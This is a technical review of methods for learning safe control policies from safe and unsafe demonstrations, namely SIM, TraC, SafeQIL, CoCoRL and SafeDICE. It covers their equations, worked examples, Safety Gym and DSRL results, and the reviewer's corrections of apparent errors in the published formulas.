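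Qiao and colleagues tested the multi-modal method on simulated robots of two types, each forbidden to enter the region where the other could go. On HalfCheetah, neither type broke its constraint, whereas a method that inferred a single constraint had violation rates of 100% and 50% for the two types. For a swimming and a walking robot, the multi-modal method lowered the violation rates, but they remained between 25% and 55%. In another test, the researchers mislabelled 20% of the trajectories in the first round, and the method recovered.

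The method assumes that no demonstrator breaks the constraint of their own group. Given the 70/30 pool, it might separate careful from reckless drivers and infer a looser constraint for the reckless ones. A person could then choose the careful policy after judging two groups instead of a hundred trajectories. This would work only if safety is the main difference between the drivers. Otherwise, the density model could group drivers by whether they turned left or right, with some reckless drivers in each group.

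### A safe set from demonstrations with unknown rewards

CoCoRL, a method by Lindner and colleagues, does not require knowledge of the demonstrators' rewards. It describes each demonstrated policy by its expected totals of a few features, such as speed or closeness to other cars. It assumes that the unknown costs are linear in these features and that every demonstrated policy is safe.

Suppose one safe driver averages 2 hard brakes and 8 close passes per run, and another averages 6 and 2. A new policy that averages 4 and 5 is halfway between them. Under any cost that is linear in these counts, its cost is the average of the two drivers' costs, so it meets every limit that they both meet. The same is true of any weighted average of the demonstrated policies. These averages form a convex set, and each of its flat faces corresponds to an ordinary cost limit. A user can then supply a new reward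 and run constrained reinforcement learning within those limits. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

In small grid environments, CoCoRL always returned safe policies. Methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did not, including one that was given the demonstrators' rewards. At a simulated road junction, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the test was to drive straight on. CoCoRL stayed safe and achieved good returns with about 200 demonstrations. Sometimes it found no policy within its limits, and the car waited before the junction.

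Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL can only combine what the demonstrators did, so it may perform badly on a new task. This is true if the features record every state-action pair separately, because the safe set then contains only blends of the demonstrated policies. With a few general features, very different behaviours can have the same feature totals, which is how the car was able to drive straight on. However, someone must choose features that capture everything relevant to safety.

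An unsafe demonstration does more damage here than in GAIL. If the careful and reckless drivers in the 70/30 pool enter as two separate policies, the safe set spans costs from 10 to 60. A reward for speed would then push the learner to the reckless end, with a cost of 60, compared with 25 for an imitator.

### SafeQIL: caution in unfamiliar states

SafeQIL uses a discriminator but does not infer a constraint. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) assume, as they did for SCOPIL, that the learner observes the task reward and can practise in the environment. They object to scoring a whole trajectory by multiplying the safety probabilities of its steps, as some constraint-inference methods do. A trajectory of 100 steps that each score 0.99 would score only 0.37, and one doubtful step could give a whole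 trajectory a low score even if it later returned to safety.

SafeQIL instead judges each state. Its discriminator estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations, and the learner's reward is in effect

$$R(s,a)=\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s).$$

If the task reward is 1, a familiar state with $\phi=0.9$ gives 0.89, and an unfamiliar one with $\phi=0.1$ gives −1.97. The learner can stop the losses by returning to familiar states. During training, a second term lowers the estimated future reward in an unfamiliar state when it exceeds the estimate for the closest demonstrated state. The published formula selects the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, so it probably contains a sign error.

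Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations per task, all free of violations, by driving simulated robots with a keyboard. They compared SafeQIL with VICRL, which infers a probability distribution over constraints, with a version of GAIL, and with SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores safety. The table gives average reward and cost over three random seeds.

| Safety-Gymnasium task | SafeQIL: reward / cost | VICRL: reward / cost | GAIL: reward / cost | SAC: reward / cost | Human: reward / cost |
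|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 5.27 / 34.22 | 21.87 / 62.97 | 7.17 / 44.80 | 27.47 / 49.15 | 11.39 / 0 |
| PointCircle2 | 27.06 / 29.28 | 26.29 / 5.49 | 11.89 / 33.95 | 58.81 / 392.20 | 24.28 / 0 |
| CarButton1 | −3.81 / 70.11 | −14.12 / 34.65 | 0.14 / 98.15 | 19.49 / 299.27 | 14.11 / 0 |
| CarPush2 | −0.62 / 57.20 | −9.05 / 55.80 | 0.76 / 87.97 | 1.50 / 245.36 | 7.46 / 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower average cost than GAIL and SAC on every task, but it was always far from matching the human, who had no violations. Its reward was negative on the button and pushing tasks, so it had hardly learned them. VICRL was clearly better on the circle task, with about the same reward and less than a fifth of the cost. With only three seeds, some differences may be noise. On CarButton1, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost was 73, larger than the average.

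The researchers also removed parts of SafeQIL one at a time on PointGoal1. Removing the penalty for unfamiliar states raised the average cost from 34 to 45, which supports including it. The evidence for the limit on optimism is weaker, because removing that limit lowered the cost to 29 and reduced the reward only slightly, although results varied more between seeds.

Unsafe demonstrations would undermine SafeQIL because its discriminator measures how familiar a state is. States from those demonstrations would count as familiar, so the learner would collect the task reward there with little or no penalty.

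Mixing driving styles may make learned policies worse even when all the demonstrations are safe. When Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the number of demonstrations from 40 to 80, 160 and 320, nearly all the methods generally performed worse. They suspect that the driver's habits changed between recording sessions, so that similar states were paired with conflicting actions. They did not test this explanation separately, but they suggest giving the policy a memory of the run so far so that it can distinguish between driving styles.

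## SIM: imitating good trajectories and avoiding bad ones

SIM, short for self-imitation, puts unsafe runs in a separate training set so that the learner can move away from them. SafeQIL and most methods that infer constraints have no such set, so they treat whatever the demonstrators did as acceptable. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) introduced SIM for constrained reinforcement learning, where the learner observes the total reward and total cost of every run. A partly trained policy, not a human, produces the first demonstrations, and the learner adds its own runs as it trains.

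Most constrained algorithms estimate how much cost will follow from each state, and errors in those estimates make the policy too cautious or too reckless. SIM doesn't need these estimates because it only checks whether a finished run exceeded the cost limit. Shiarlis and colleagues taught an imitator to avoid bad demonstrations in 2016, and MixGAIL used crash data in 2020, though Hoang and colleagues believed they were the first to use bad demonstrations this way.

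### Good, bad and neither

SIM labels a trajectory $\tau$ from its total reward $R(\tau)$, its total cost $C(\tau)$ and the cost limit $b$:

- It is good if $R(\tau)\ge R_G$ and $C(\tau)\le b$.
- It is bad if $R(\tau)<R_B$ or $C(\tau)>b$.

The upper threshold $R_G$ stays close to the starting policy's average reward. The lower threshold $R_B$ is the average reward of the latest batch of runs minus one standard deviation, up to a ceiling. If $R_G$ is 15, the ceiling is 10.

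Suppose the cost limit is 18 and the reward thresholds are 15 and 10. A run that earns 16 at a cost of 12 is good, and one that earns 16 at a cost of 19 is bad. A run that earns 12 within the limit belongs to neither set. A run that earns 8 is bad even if its cost is zero, so "bad" covers more than "unsafe". This stops the learner from settling on safe but useless behavior, such as standing still. However, a run with a cost of 19 gets the same label as one with a cost of 190.

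With a limit of 15, this rule would separate the 70/30 pool perfectly if the safe runs earned enough reward. CCIL could not do this because it used only the pool's average cost.

### The direct solution: two discriminators

The learner's occupancy measure $\rho_\pi$ should be close to that of the good set, $\rho_G$, and far from that of the bad set, $\rho_B$. Hoang and colleagues measure both distances with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

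$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. All the occupancy measures here are normalised. The objective is

$$\min_\pi\; w\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_G)-(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_B),$$

where $w$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between approaching and avoiding. This difference of divergences is convex in $\rho_\pi$ only if $w$ is at least one half.

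The natural way to solve this with GAIL is to train two discriminators, one to separate the learner's steps from good ones and the other to separate them from bad ones. Their outputs give the density ratios in the reward

$$r(s,a)=w\log\frac{\rho_G(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}+(1-w)\log\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_B(s,a)}.$$

The first term attracts the policy to good behaviour and the second repels it from bad behaviour.

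A method can also use two discriminators that both pull the policy toward the demonstrations. *Goal-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration for Robotic Cloth Manipulation* (2022) uses one for the demonstrations as a whole and another for the goal states within them, and trains the policy to fool both.

Hoang and colleagues found the version with one attracting and one repelling discriminator highly unstable, which they attribute to having two adversaries. The formula suggests some reasons. The repelling term has no upper bound, because $\rho_\pi/\rho_B$ becomes infinite wherever the policy goes but the bad runs never did. The two estimates also have separate errors. With $w=\tfrac12$, $\rho_\pi$ cancels and the true reward is half of $\log(\rho_G/\rho_B)$, but both discriminators still have to track the changing policy to estimate it.

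### SIM's single classifier

SIM replaces the two discriminators with one classifier, $K$. It compares bad data with a mixture that is half good data and half the learner's own,

$$\rho_{\text{mix}}=\tfrac12\big(\rho_G+\rho_\pi\big).$$

The classifier learns to output values near 1 for bad steps and near 0 for the mixture, by maximising

$$J(K,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_B}[\log K]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\rho_G}[\log(1-K)]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log(1-K)].$$

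The calculation is the same as for GAIL's discriminator. At the optimum, $K/(1-K)$ equals $\rho_B/\rho_{\text{mix}}$.

The policy then tries to make the mixture as different as possible from the bad data, which means maximising $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\text{mix}}\|\rho_B)$. By the definition of KL divergence, the first distribution goes on top of the fraction:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\text{mix}}\|\rho_B)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\text{mix}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\rho_{\text{mix}}}{\rho_B}\right].$$

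The good half of the mixture is outside the policy's control, so the policy can raise this only through its own steps. Its reward should therefore be

$$r(s,a)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{mix}}(s,a)}{\rho_B(s,a)}=\log\frac{1-K(s,a)}{K(s,a)}.$$

Hoang and colleagues print the fraction upside down in their equation 3 and repeat the error in their algorithm, where the reward is $\log\frac{K}{1-K}$. With $K$ trained as above, that reward would push the policy towards the bad data. However, their appendix gives a different loss for $K$, which they used to make training more stable. This loss reverses the classifier's labels, so $K$ is low on bad data and the printed reward has the right sign, which may be why the experiments worked.

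In the 70/30 pool, unsafe steps make up 6% of the unsafe runs and 1% of the safe ones. An exact imitator of the whole pool takes them 2.5% of the time, so they make up 1.75% of the mixture. If the classifier can only tell unsafe steps from safe ones, the reward is $\log(1.75/6)=-1.23$ for an unsafe step and 0.04 for a safe one. The safe steps within unsafe runs do little harm because they are about as common in the mixture as in those runs. GAIL would give safe and unsafe steps the same reward here.

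Once the policy is as safe as the good runs, the mixture contains 1% unsafe steps and the reward for an unsafe step falls to −1.79. The signal gets stronger as the policy improves, whereas in GAIL it fades. Training in SIM is cooperative because the classifier's task becomes easier as the policy moves further from the bad runs.

A drawback of cooperation is that SIM can reinforce whatever the policy already does, because steps the policy takes more often make up more of the mixture and get a higher reward. Any behaviour missing from the bad set also scores well, even if it is useless. The labels limit this problem, because useless runs with a task reward below $R_B$ enter the bad set and lose their high score. The task reward affects SIM's policy only through these labels.

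Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the policy and record a batch of trajectories.
2. Update $R_B$ and add the new trajectories to the good and bad sets.
3. Take a gradient step on the classifier.
4. Take a reinforcement learning step on the policy, using the classifier's reward.

### An example with six states

Hoang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small environment in which every run starts at $s_0$ and ends at $s_5$. From $s_0$ the policy goes to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. From $s_1$ it goes to $s_2$, $s_3$ or $s_4$, each with probability one third. States $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$ lead straight to $s_5$, so there are four possible routes. Visiting $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$ gives rewards of 2, 3, 1 and 2 and costs of 1, 1, 3 and 1, respectively.

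| Route | Reward | Cost | Probability at the start | Probability without the bad route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0,s_1,s_3,s_5$ | 3 | 4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| $s_0,s_1,s_4,s_5$ | 4 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| $s_0,s_1,s_2,s_5$ | 5 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| $s_0,s_2,s_5$ | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The starting policy's expected reward is $(3+4+5)/6+3/2=3.5$. The first route earns less than that average and is the only one to break the limit, so it is bad. The example doesn't specify the limit, but any value from 2 up to just under 4 fits. Removing the bad route and rescaling the other probabilities raises the expected reward to $(4+5+3\times3)/5=3.6$.

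The expected cost falls from $(4+2+2)/6+1/2\approx1.83$ to $(2+2+3)/5=1.4$. Hoang and colleagues report 2 and 1.6, which don't match the costs in their table, but the conclusion is the same.

The gain in reward is small because the new policy still usually takes the shortest route, which earns only 3. SIM's full labelling rule is more selective. With $R_G$ at 3.5, only the routes worth 4 and 5 count as good, and a policy that split its runs evenly between them would average a reward of 4.5 and a cost of 2.

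### What the propositions guarantee

The theory covers a simpler method based on behavioural cloning, which raises the log-probability of good trajectories and lowers a bounded function of the log-probability of bad ones. Without the bound, the method could keep improving its score indefinitely by making bad trajectories less likely. Hoang and colleagues prove that a policy that never produces a bad trajectory and produces all the others in their original proportions, if such a policy exists, is optimal for the cloning objective. They then compare this policy with the starting policy $\pi_0$.

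- **Proposition 1** assumes that $\pi_0$ meets the cost limit on average, and that the bad set contains the trajectories that break the limit and earn no more than $\pi_0$'s average. The new policy then meets the limit and earns at least as much as $\pi_0$.
- **Proposition 2** concerns learning from the bad set alone. The learner still avoids the bad trajectories, but nothing determines how it divides its runs among the rest, so it may earn less than $\pi_0$.
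- **Proposition 3** changes the bad set. If it contains the trajectories with above-average cost and no more than average reward, the new policy is at least as good as $\pi_0$ on both measures. If it contains every trajectory that breaks the limit, the new policy meets the limit even if $\pi_0$ did not. The second result needs only a yes-or-no label for each trajectory, so the cost function can be unknown.

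The gain in Proposition 1 has an exact formula. If $\bar R$ is the starting policy's expected reward and $P_0$ gives its probabilities, the gain is

$$\frac{\sum_{\tau\text{ bad}}P_0(\tau)\,\big(\bar R-R(\tau)\big)}{1-P_0(\text{bad})}.$$

In the six-state example this is $\tfrac16\times0.5\div\tfrac56=0.1$, as expected.

The proof of Proposition 2 uses three routes with rewards of 2, 3 and 8, which $\pi_0$ takes with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The expected reward of $\pi_0$ is therefore 5.8 (the paper prints 5.6). A learner that avoids the first route, which is bad, but takes the second 80% of the time has an expected reward of only 4.

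Proposition 2 also states that the learner will meet the cost limit. This is not true in general, because the bad set leaves out trajectories that break the limit but earn more than average. A learner with no good data could choose such trajectories every time. The claim would hold if the bad set contained every trajectory that breaks the limit, as in the second part of Proposition 3.

Propositions 1 and 3 assume a policy that removes the bad trajectories and keeps the rest in proportion, but often no such policy exists. Suppose a driver passes two places where speeding is tempting, each act of speeding costs 1 and the limit is 1, so the driver may speed once but not twice. A policy that doesn't observe whether it has already sped can't reproduce both the trajectories that speed only at the first place and those that speed only at the second without sometimes speeding twice. Random events,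 such as a skid, can also make a bad trajectory impossible to rule out, which undermines Proposition 2 too. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy may not exist. They chose the occupancy-measure version for SIM because cloning needs too much data, but none of the guarantees covers SIM itself.

### Results in Safety Gym

Hoang and colleagues tested SIM on Safety Gym's goal, button and pushing tasks, each with a simple point robot and with a car. The cost limit was 18. They trained the starting policy with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier, under a looser limit of 28. The looser limit produced more high-reward runs, many of which were unsafe, but enough runs still met the limit of 18.

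On all six tasks, with six random seeds each, SIM stayed within the limit and earned more reward than any of the four constrained algorithms. On the two pushing tasks, it matched or beat an unconstrained algorithm. PPO-Lagrangian came second overall. The size of each gain is hard to state precisely because the main results are learning curves rather than final scores.

Part of SIM's advantage may come from a head start, because the best starting policies had already trained for 30 million steps. However, SIM also beat PPO-Lagrangian on the two tasks where Hoang and colleagues tried starting policies trained for only 10 million steps.

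The experiments compared SIM with three versions of GAIL on two tasks, pressing buttons and pushing a box with the car. One version imitated the good runs, another used only the bad runs, and the third had the two discriminators described above. SIM did clearly better than all three and trained more steadily. This supports the argument against using two discriminators, although two tasks are a narrow test and better tuning might have helped GAIL.

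Removing either the good data or the bad data also made SIM do worse on both tasks. The drop without good data makes sense, because a learner that only avoids bad runs has nothing to steer it towards useful ones. The drop without bad data is less informative. Hoang and colleagues describe simply deleting the bad-data term from the classifier's objective, but the classifier would then have only one class to learn from and could output zero everywhere. Comparing SIM with GAIL trained on good runs is a better test of what the bad data add.

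Behavioural cloning of good demonstrations earned the most reward on the two goal-reaching tasks but exceeded the cost limit, even though every good demonstration stays within it. Adding the bad demonstrations to cloning, as in the theory, produced policies that were either unsafe or low in reward. Training in the environment therefore seems to matter as much as the good and bad labels.

### Labels during practice, and when SIM fails

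In one appendix experiment, SIM was trained without access to the costs. It started from a policy trained only for reward, and an automated judge marked each run that exceeded the cost limit. SIM produced safe policies with competitive rewards on both tasks tested. This setting is the closest to learning from labelled human recordings, but the judge has to keep labelling new runs throughout training. At 1,000 steps per run, 30 million steps would be 30,000 runs, too many for a person to review.

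Many runs in the bad set are also real violations that the learner committed, so running SIM on a physical robot would involve actual collisions.

SIM also needs good trajectories to imitate. Hoang and colleagues warn that it will not work where feasible trajectories are hard to generate, such as under a very strict limit. On the point robot's pushing task, one of their six training runs from random initial policies never reached a high reward. Using a moving threshold for $R_G$, set two standard deviations above the latest batch's average, corrected this failure. However, the moving threshold performed worse than the fixed one when the policy could reach the fixed one.

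### TraC: the same idea without practice

In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) apply the same scheme of imitating good trajectories and avoiding bad ones to stored data alone. Their method, TraC, needs the total reward and cost of every recorded trajectory. It ranks the safe trajectories by reward and labels the top half or top quarter desirable, depending on the simulator. It labels all unsafe trajectories undesirable, along with the lower-reward half of the safe ones in Safety-Gymnasium.

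TraC has no separate discriminator. The policy itself serves as the classifier. The program first clones the whole dataset to get a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then scores each trajectory by how much more likely the new policy makes its actions:

$$\psi(\tau)=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

The predicted probability that the trajectory is desirable is $1/(1+e^{-\psi})$. Training adjusts the policy so that these predictions match the labels, with extra weight on desirable trajectories with higher reward.

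At first the two policies are identical, so every score is 0 and every prediction is 50%. Suppose $\alpha=0.2$, there is no discounting, and the new policy makes each action in a 100-step trajectory 5% more likely. The score is then $0.2\times100\times\log1.05\approx0.98$ and the prediction is 73%. For an undesirable trajectory, training lowers the score, but this effect fades once the prediction is close to zero, so TraC avoids the runaway penalty of plain cloning with bad data.

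However, giving an unsafe run a low score makes all its actions less likely, including the 940 safe steps in each unsafe run of the 70/30 pool. Only desirable runs containing similar steps can offset this. SIM's classifier compares individual steps, so it is less affected. In some simulators, TraC also trains on segments of runs. In MetaDrive, each segment is a quarter of a run and gets the whole run's label, so some "undesirable" segments may contain no violation.

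Gong and colleagues tested TraC on all 38 DSRL tasks, with three cost limits and three seeds per task. The table compares TraC with cloning, B2R and CDT, a sequence model that takes a target reward and cost as inputs. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced B2R, which trains a model similar to CDT on safe trajectories only. A cost above 1 in the table exceeds the limit.

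| Method | Safety-Gymnasium: reward / cost | BulletSafetyGym: reward / cost | MetaDrive: reward / cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all data | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 |
| Cloning safe data | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
| TraC | 0.40 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 34 |
| B2R | 0.42 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.62 | 35 |

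TraC stayed within the limit on three more tasks than cloning the safe data did, and earned nearly three times as much reward in MetaDrive. The unsafe runs may not account for most of this improvement, because TraC also favours safe runs with high rewards, while the cloning baseline copies all safe runs equally. On the three tasks where Gong and colleagues trained TraC on desirable runs alone, it still earned high rewards at fairly low cost, and adding the undesirable runs improved its results further.

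B2R's results raise the same doubt, since it discards every unsafe trajectory and still did slightly better overall. Su and colleagues argue that TraC's two-way labels are too coarse. Their comparison is less clear in MetaDrive, where they report a reward of 0.35 and a cost of 0.05 for TraC, while Gong and colleagues found a reward of 0.53 and a cost of 0.55. B2R's reward is higher than both of these rewards.

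Cloning the data first was essential. Without it, TraC's average reward in BulletSafetyGym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and its cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. Replacing only the reference policy with a uniform one left the reward unchanged and raised the average cost to 0.99. Nearly all of that increase came from one task, in which a four-legged robot runs in a circle. Cloning may therefore help mainly by giving the policy a good starting point.

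Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, who also developed TraC, later relaxed its need for recorded rewards and costs in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025). The newer method keeps a similar score but learns from human judgements of which of two segments performs the task better and whether each segment is safe. It uses a Lagrange multiplier to enforce safety.

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) reduces the labelling further. Its program learns to score whole trajectories from comparisons of which short clip looks safer, then clones the safest trajectories. It checks the selection with 200 yes-or-no labels, and the check has at most a 10% chance of approving a selection that is more than a quarter unsafe. This guarantee covers the training data, not the policy. The check approved a selection on only 4 of 15 tasks, and on the other 11 the program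 used an unapproved one. The resulting policies met the cost limit on 12 of the 15 tasks, as many as policies cloned from the truly safe trajectories.

Haroon and Fleming also tried weighting individual steps instead of selecting whole trajectories. Even with exact costs, the resulting policies had costs as high as 235 and 169 on two running tasks with a cost limit of 20. They attribute the failure to splitting up manoeuvres that are safe only as a whole. This explanation favours labelling entire runs, as SIM and TraC do.

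## SafeDICE: removing known unsafe behaviour from unlabelled data

TraC needs the total reward and cost of every stored trajectory. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) needs only a few trajectories labelled as unsafe and a large unlabelled set that mixes safe and unsafe runs. It works without rewards, costs or access to the environment. Accident reports and user complaints can supply the unsafe labels, but nobody reviews the uneventful runs to label them safe.

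### Why moving away from unsafe data fails

An obvious approach is to stay close to the unlabelled data while moving as far as possible from the unsafe data. Write $\rho_U$ and $\rho_N$ for the normalised occupancy measures of the unlabelled and unsafe sets. The policy would then solve

$$\min_\pi\;-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_N)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_U),$$

where $\beta$ sets the pull towards the unlabelled data. Jang and colleagues reject this because KL divergence has no upper bound. It becomes infinite as soon as the policy takes one step that never occurs in the unsafe runs. A policy that copies the reckless drivers 99% of the time and does something harmless and new in the other 1% therefore gets a perfect score, the same as a careful driver. SIM's version with two discriminators had a repelling term with the same defect. UNIQ, a later method, still trains away from undesirable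 behaviour, but with a different objective.

### Subtracting the unsafe share

SafeDICE instead treats the unlabelled data as a mixture. If $\rho_P$ is the occupancy measure of the safe (preferred) behaviour and $\alpha$ is the unsafe share, then

$$\rho_U=(1-\alpha)\rho_P+\alpha\rho_N,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho_P=\frac{\rho_U-\alpha\rho_N}{1-\alpha}.$$

Subtracting 0.3 times the unsafe distribution from the 70/30 pool's distribution and dividing the result by 0.7 gives the distribution of the safe runs, even though none of them are labelled. The policy can then imitate this distribution, which is an ordinary matching problem with a finite best score.

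The formula assumes that the labelled unsafe runs are typical of the unsafe runs in the unlabelled set. It also needs $\alpha$, which is unknown. The derivation below treats $\alpha$ as known until the policy is complete.

### DemoDICE, the method that SafeDICE adapts

Most of the machinery comes from Kim, Seo and colleagues, in *DemoDICE*, who worked with the opposite labels. Their learner has a few expert demonstrations and a large set of unknown quality. With $\rho_E$ for the expert's distribution, it minimises

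$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_E)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_U).$$

The first term trains the policy to imitate the expert. The second keeps it in regions the data cover, because a few expert runs show only a small part of the environment.

The second term also pulls the policy towards whatever bad behaviour the large set contains. Suppose bad steps make up 10% of the expert's steps and 70% of those in the large set, and $\beta=1$. If the policy could match any distribution, the best compromise would be proportional to $\sqrt{\rho_E\rho_U}$, in which 34% of steps are bad. In *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out that this bias disappears only when $\beta$ is zero, and then nothing keeps the policy near the data. Their method, RelaxDICE, imposes little penalty until the policy visits a state-action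 pair more often than a set multiple of its frequency in the data. It beat the best earlier method by over 30% on average across 22 settings with very poor supplementary data.

SafeDICE drops the second term. The mixture formula implies that $\rho_P$ is never more than $1/(1-\alpha)$ times $\rho_U$, or 1.43 times when $\alpha=0.3$, so the unlabelled data cover everything the learner should imitate. This is an advantage over other DICE methods for imitation. According to *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset*, those methods either make a strict assumption about coverage or add a regularising term that limits performance.

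### From the flow constraint to cloning weights

The learner looks for a distribution $\rho$ as close as possible to the subtracted one:

$$\max_{\rho\ge0}\;-\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\rho\,\Big\|\,\frac{\rho_U-\alpha\rho_N}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

subject, for every state $s$, to

$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}T(s|\bar s,\bar a)\,\rho(\bar s,\bar a).$$

Here $p_0$ gives the starting probabilities and $T$ the probability of each next state. This equation is the Bellman flow constraint, which every valid occupancy measure satisfies. Without it, errors in the subtraction could produce visit frequencies that no policy can achieve, such as many visits to a junction that few trips reach.

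The Lagrangian has a multiplier $\nu(s)$ for each state's flow constraint. Each unit of $\rho(s,a)$ counts as outflow from $s$ and discounted inflow to the next state $s'$, so it adds $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)$ to the Lagrangian.

**The weight.** The learner can't sample from the unknown $\rho$, but it can sample from the stored data. SafeDICE therefore replaces $\rho$ with the weight $w=\rho/\rho_U$, which states how much more often the desired policy should visit a pair than the unlabelled data do. The objective becomes

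$$L(w,\nu)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_U}\big[w\,(A_\nu-\log w)\big],$$

with

$$A_\nu(s,a)=r_\alpha(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s),\qquad r_\alpha=\log\frac{\rho_U-\alpha\rho_N}{(1-\alpha)\rho_U}.$$

The term $r_\alpha$ acts as a reward, $\nu$ as a value function and $A_\nu$ as an advantage, even though the data contain no rewards. With the true $\alpha$, the reward equals $\log(\rho_P/\rho_U)$.

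**The discriminator.** A classifier supplies the ratio inside $r_\alpha$. Jang and colleagues train $D$ to give high values to the labelled unsafe steps and low values to the unlabelled ones. As in GAIL, the density ratio follows from the output, $\rho_N/\rho_U=D/(1-D)$, and so

$$r_\alpha(s,a)=\log\frac{1-(1+\alpha)D(s,a)}{(1-\alpha)\big(1-D(s,a)\big)}.$$

**The closed form.** The problem is convex, so the learner may solve for $w$ first and $\nu$ second. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $A_\nu-\log w-1=0$, and therefore

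$$w=e^{A_\nu-1}.$$

Substituting this back turns $w(A_\nu-\log w)$ into $w$ itself and leaves a single minimisation:

$$\min_\nu\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_U}\big[e^{A_\nu(s,a)-1}\big].$$

This is convex in the values of $\nu$, though not in the parameters of the neural network that represents them.

**The policy.** The last step is weighted behavioural cloning on the unlabelled set, which minimises $-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_U}[w(s,a)\log\pi(a|s)]$.

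If the subtraction were exact, it would give the safe distribution, which already satisfies the flow constraint. The best $\nu$ would then be the same constant everywhere, and the weights would be $\rho_P/\rho_U$. The constraint matters only when the estimates contain errors. When Jang and colleagues removed it on a simulated walking task, the results got worse, so it does correct some errors in practice.

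SafeDICE keeps GAIL's discriminator but drops its adversarial game with the policy. The discriminator learns to distinguish two fixed datasets, so the program trains it once and then freezes it, which means the policy's behaviour cannot change the reward.

The published code replaces the second term of the objective with $\log\mathbb{E}_{\rho_U}[e^{A_\nu}]$, because the exponential made training unstable. Adding a constant to $\nu$ leaves this version unchanged, so it determines the weights only up to a common factor, and the program divides them by their average. A gradient estimated from a small batch is biased when the objective contains the logarithm of an expectation, a problem that *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) identified in an earlier method. The bias is probably small here, because each batch has 512 pairs and the true weights never exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$.

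### Discriminator-weighted cloning

A simpler option is to use the discriminator's output directly as the cloning weight. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) does this with expert demonstrations and a large unlabelled set. A classifier trained to separate the two sets learns to reject everything unlabelled, including the good steps, so the paper's method, DWBC, has to avoid this.

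DWBC trains its discriminator with positive-unlabelled learning, which fits a classifier when only one class has labels. It estimates how much of the loss on unlabelled data comes from hidden expert steps and subtracts that part. The user has to supply $\eta$, the expert share of the unlabelled set. The discriminator also receives the policy's $\log\pi(a|s)$ as an input, so it recognises expert actions better as the policy improves, and in turn gives the policy better weights. This differs from GAIL, where the policy and discriminator are trained against each other.

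An unlabelled step gets the weight $1/(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's output, which is high for expert behaviour and clipped to between 0.1 and 0.9. The weights run from about 1.1 to 10. If one unlabelled step in ten is expert, the other nine together have as much weight as the expert one, even if the discriminator separates them perfectly. The labelled expert steps have their own adjustable weight, which helps to offset this.

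Xu and colleagues compared DWBC with five alternatives on 36 datasets from simulated robots, and it scored highest on 27. DemoDICE nearly matched it on some datasets that combined expert and random runs. On nine of twelve mixed-quality datasets, however, DemoDICE scored below 3 out of 100, while DWBC scored between 28 and 73. Xu and colleagues attribute DemoDICE's low scores to its pull towards the unlabelled data. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) argues that DWBC's discriminator, which takes $\log\pi$ as an input, is not guaranteed to estimate the state-action distribution. In its experiments, DemoDICE and DWBC each did well on only one of two types of data.

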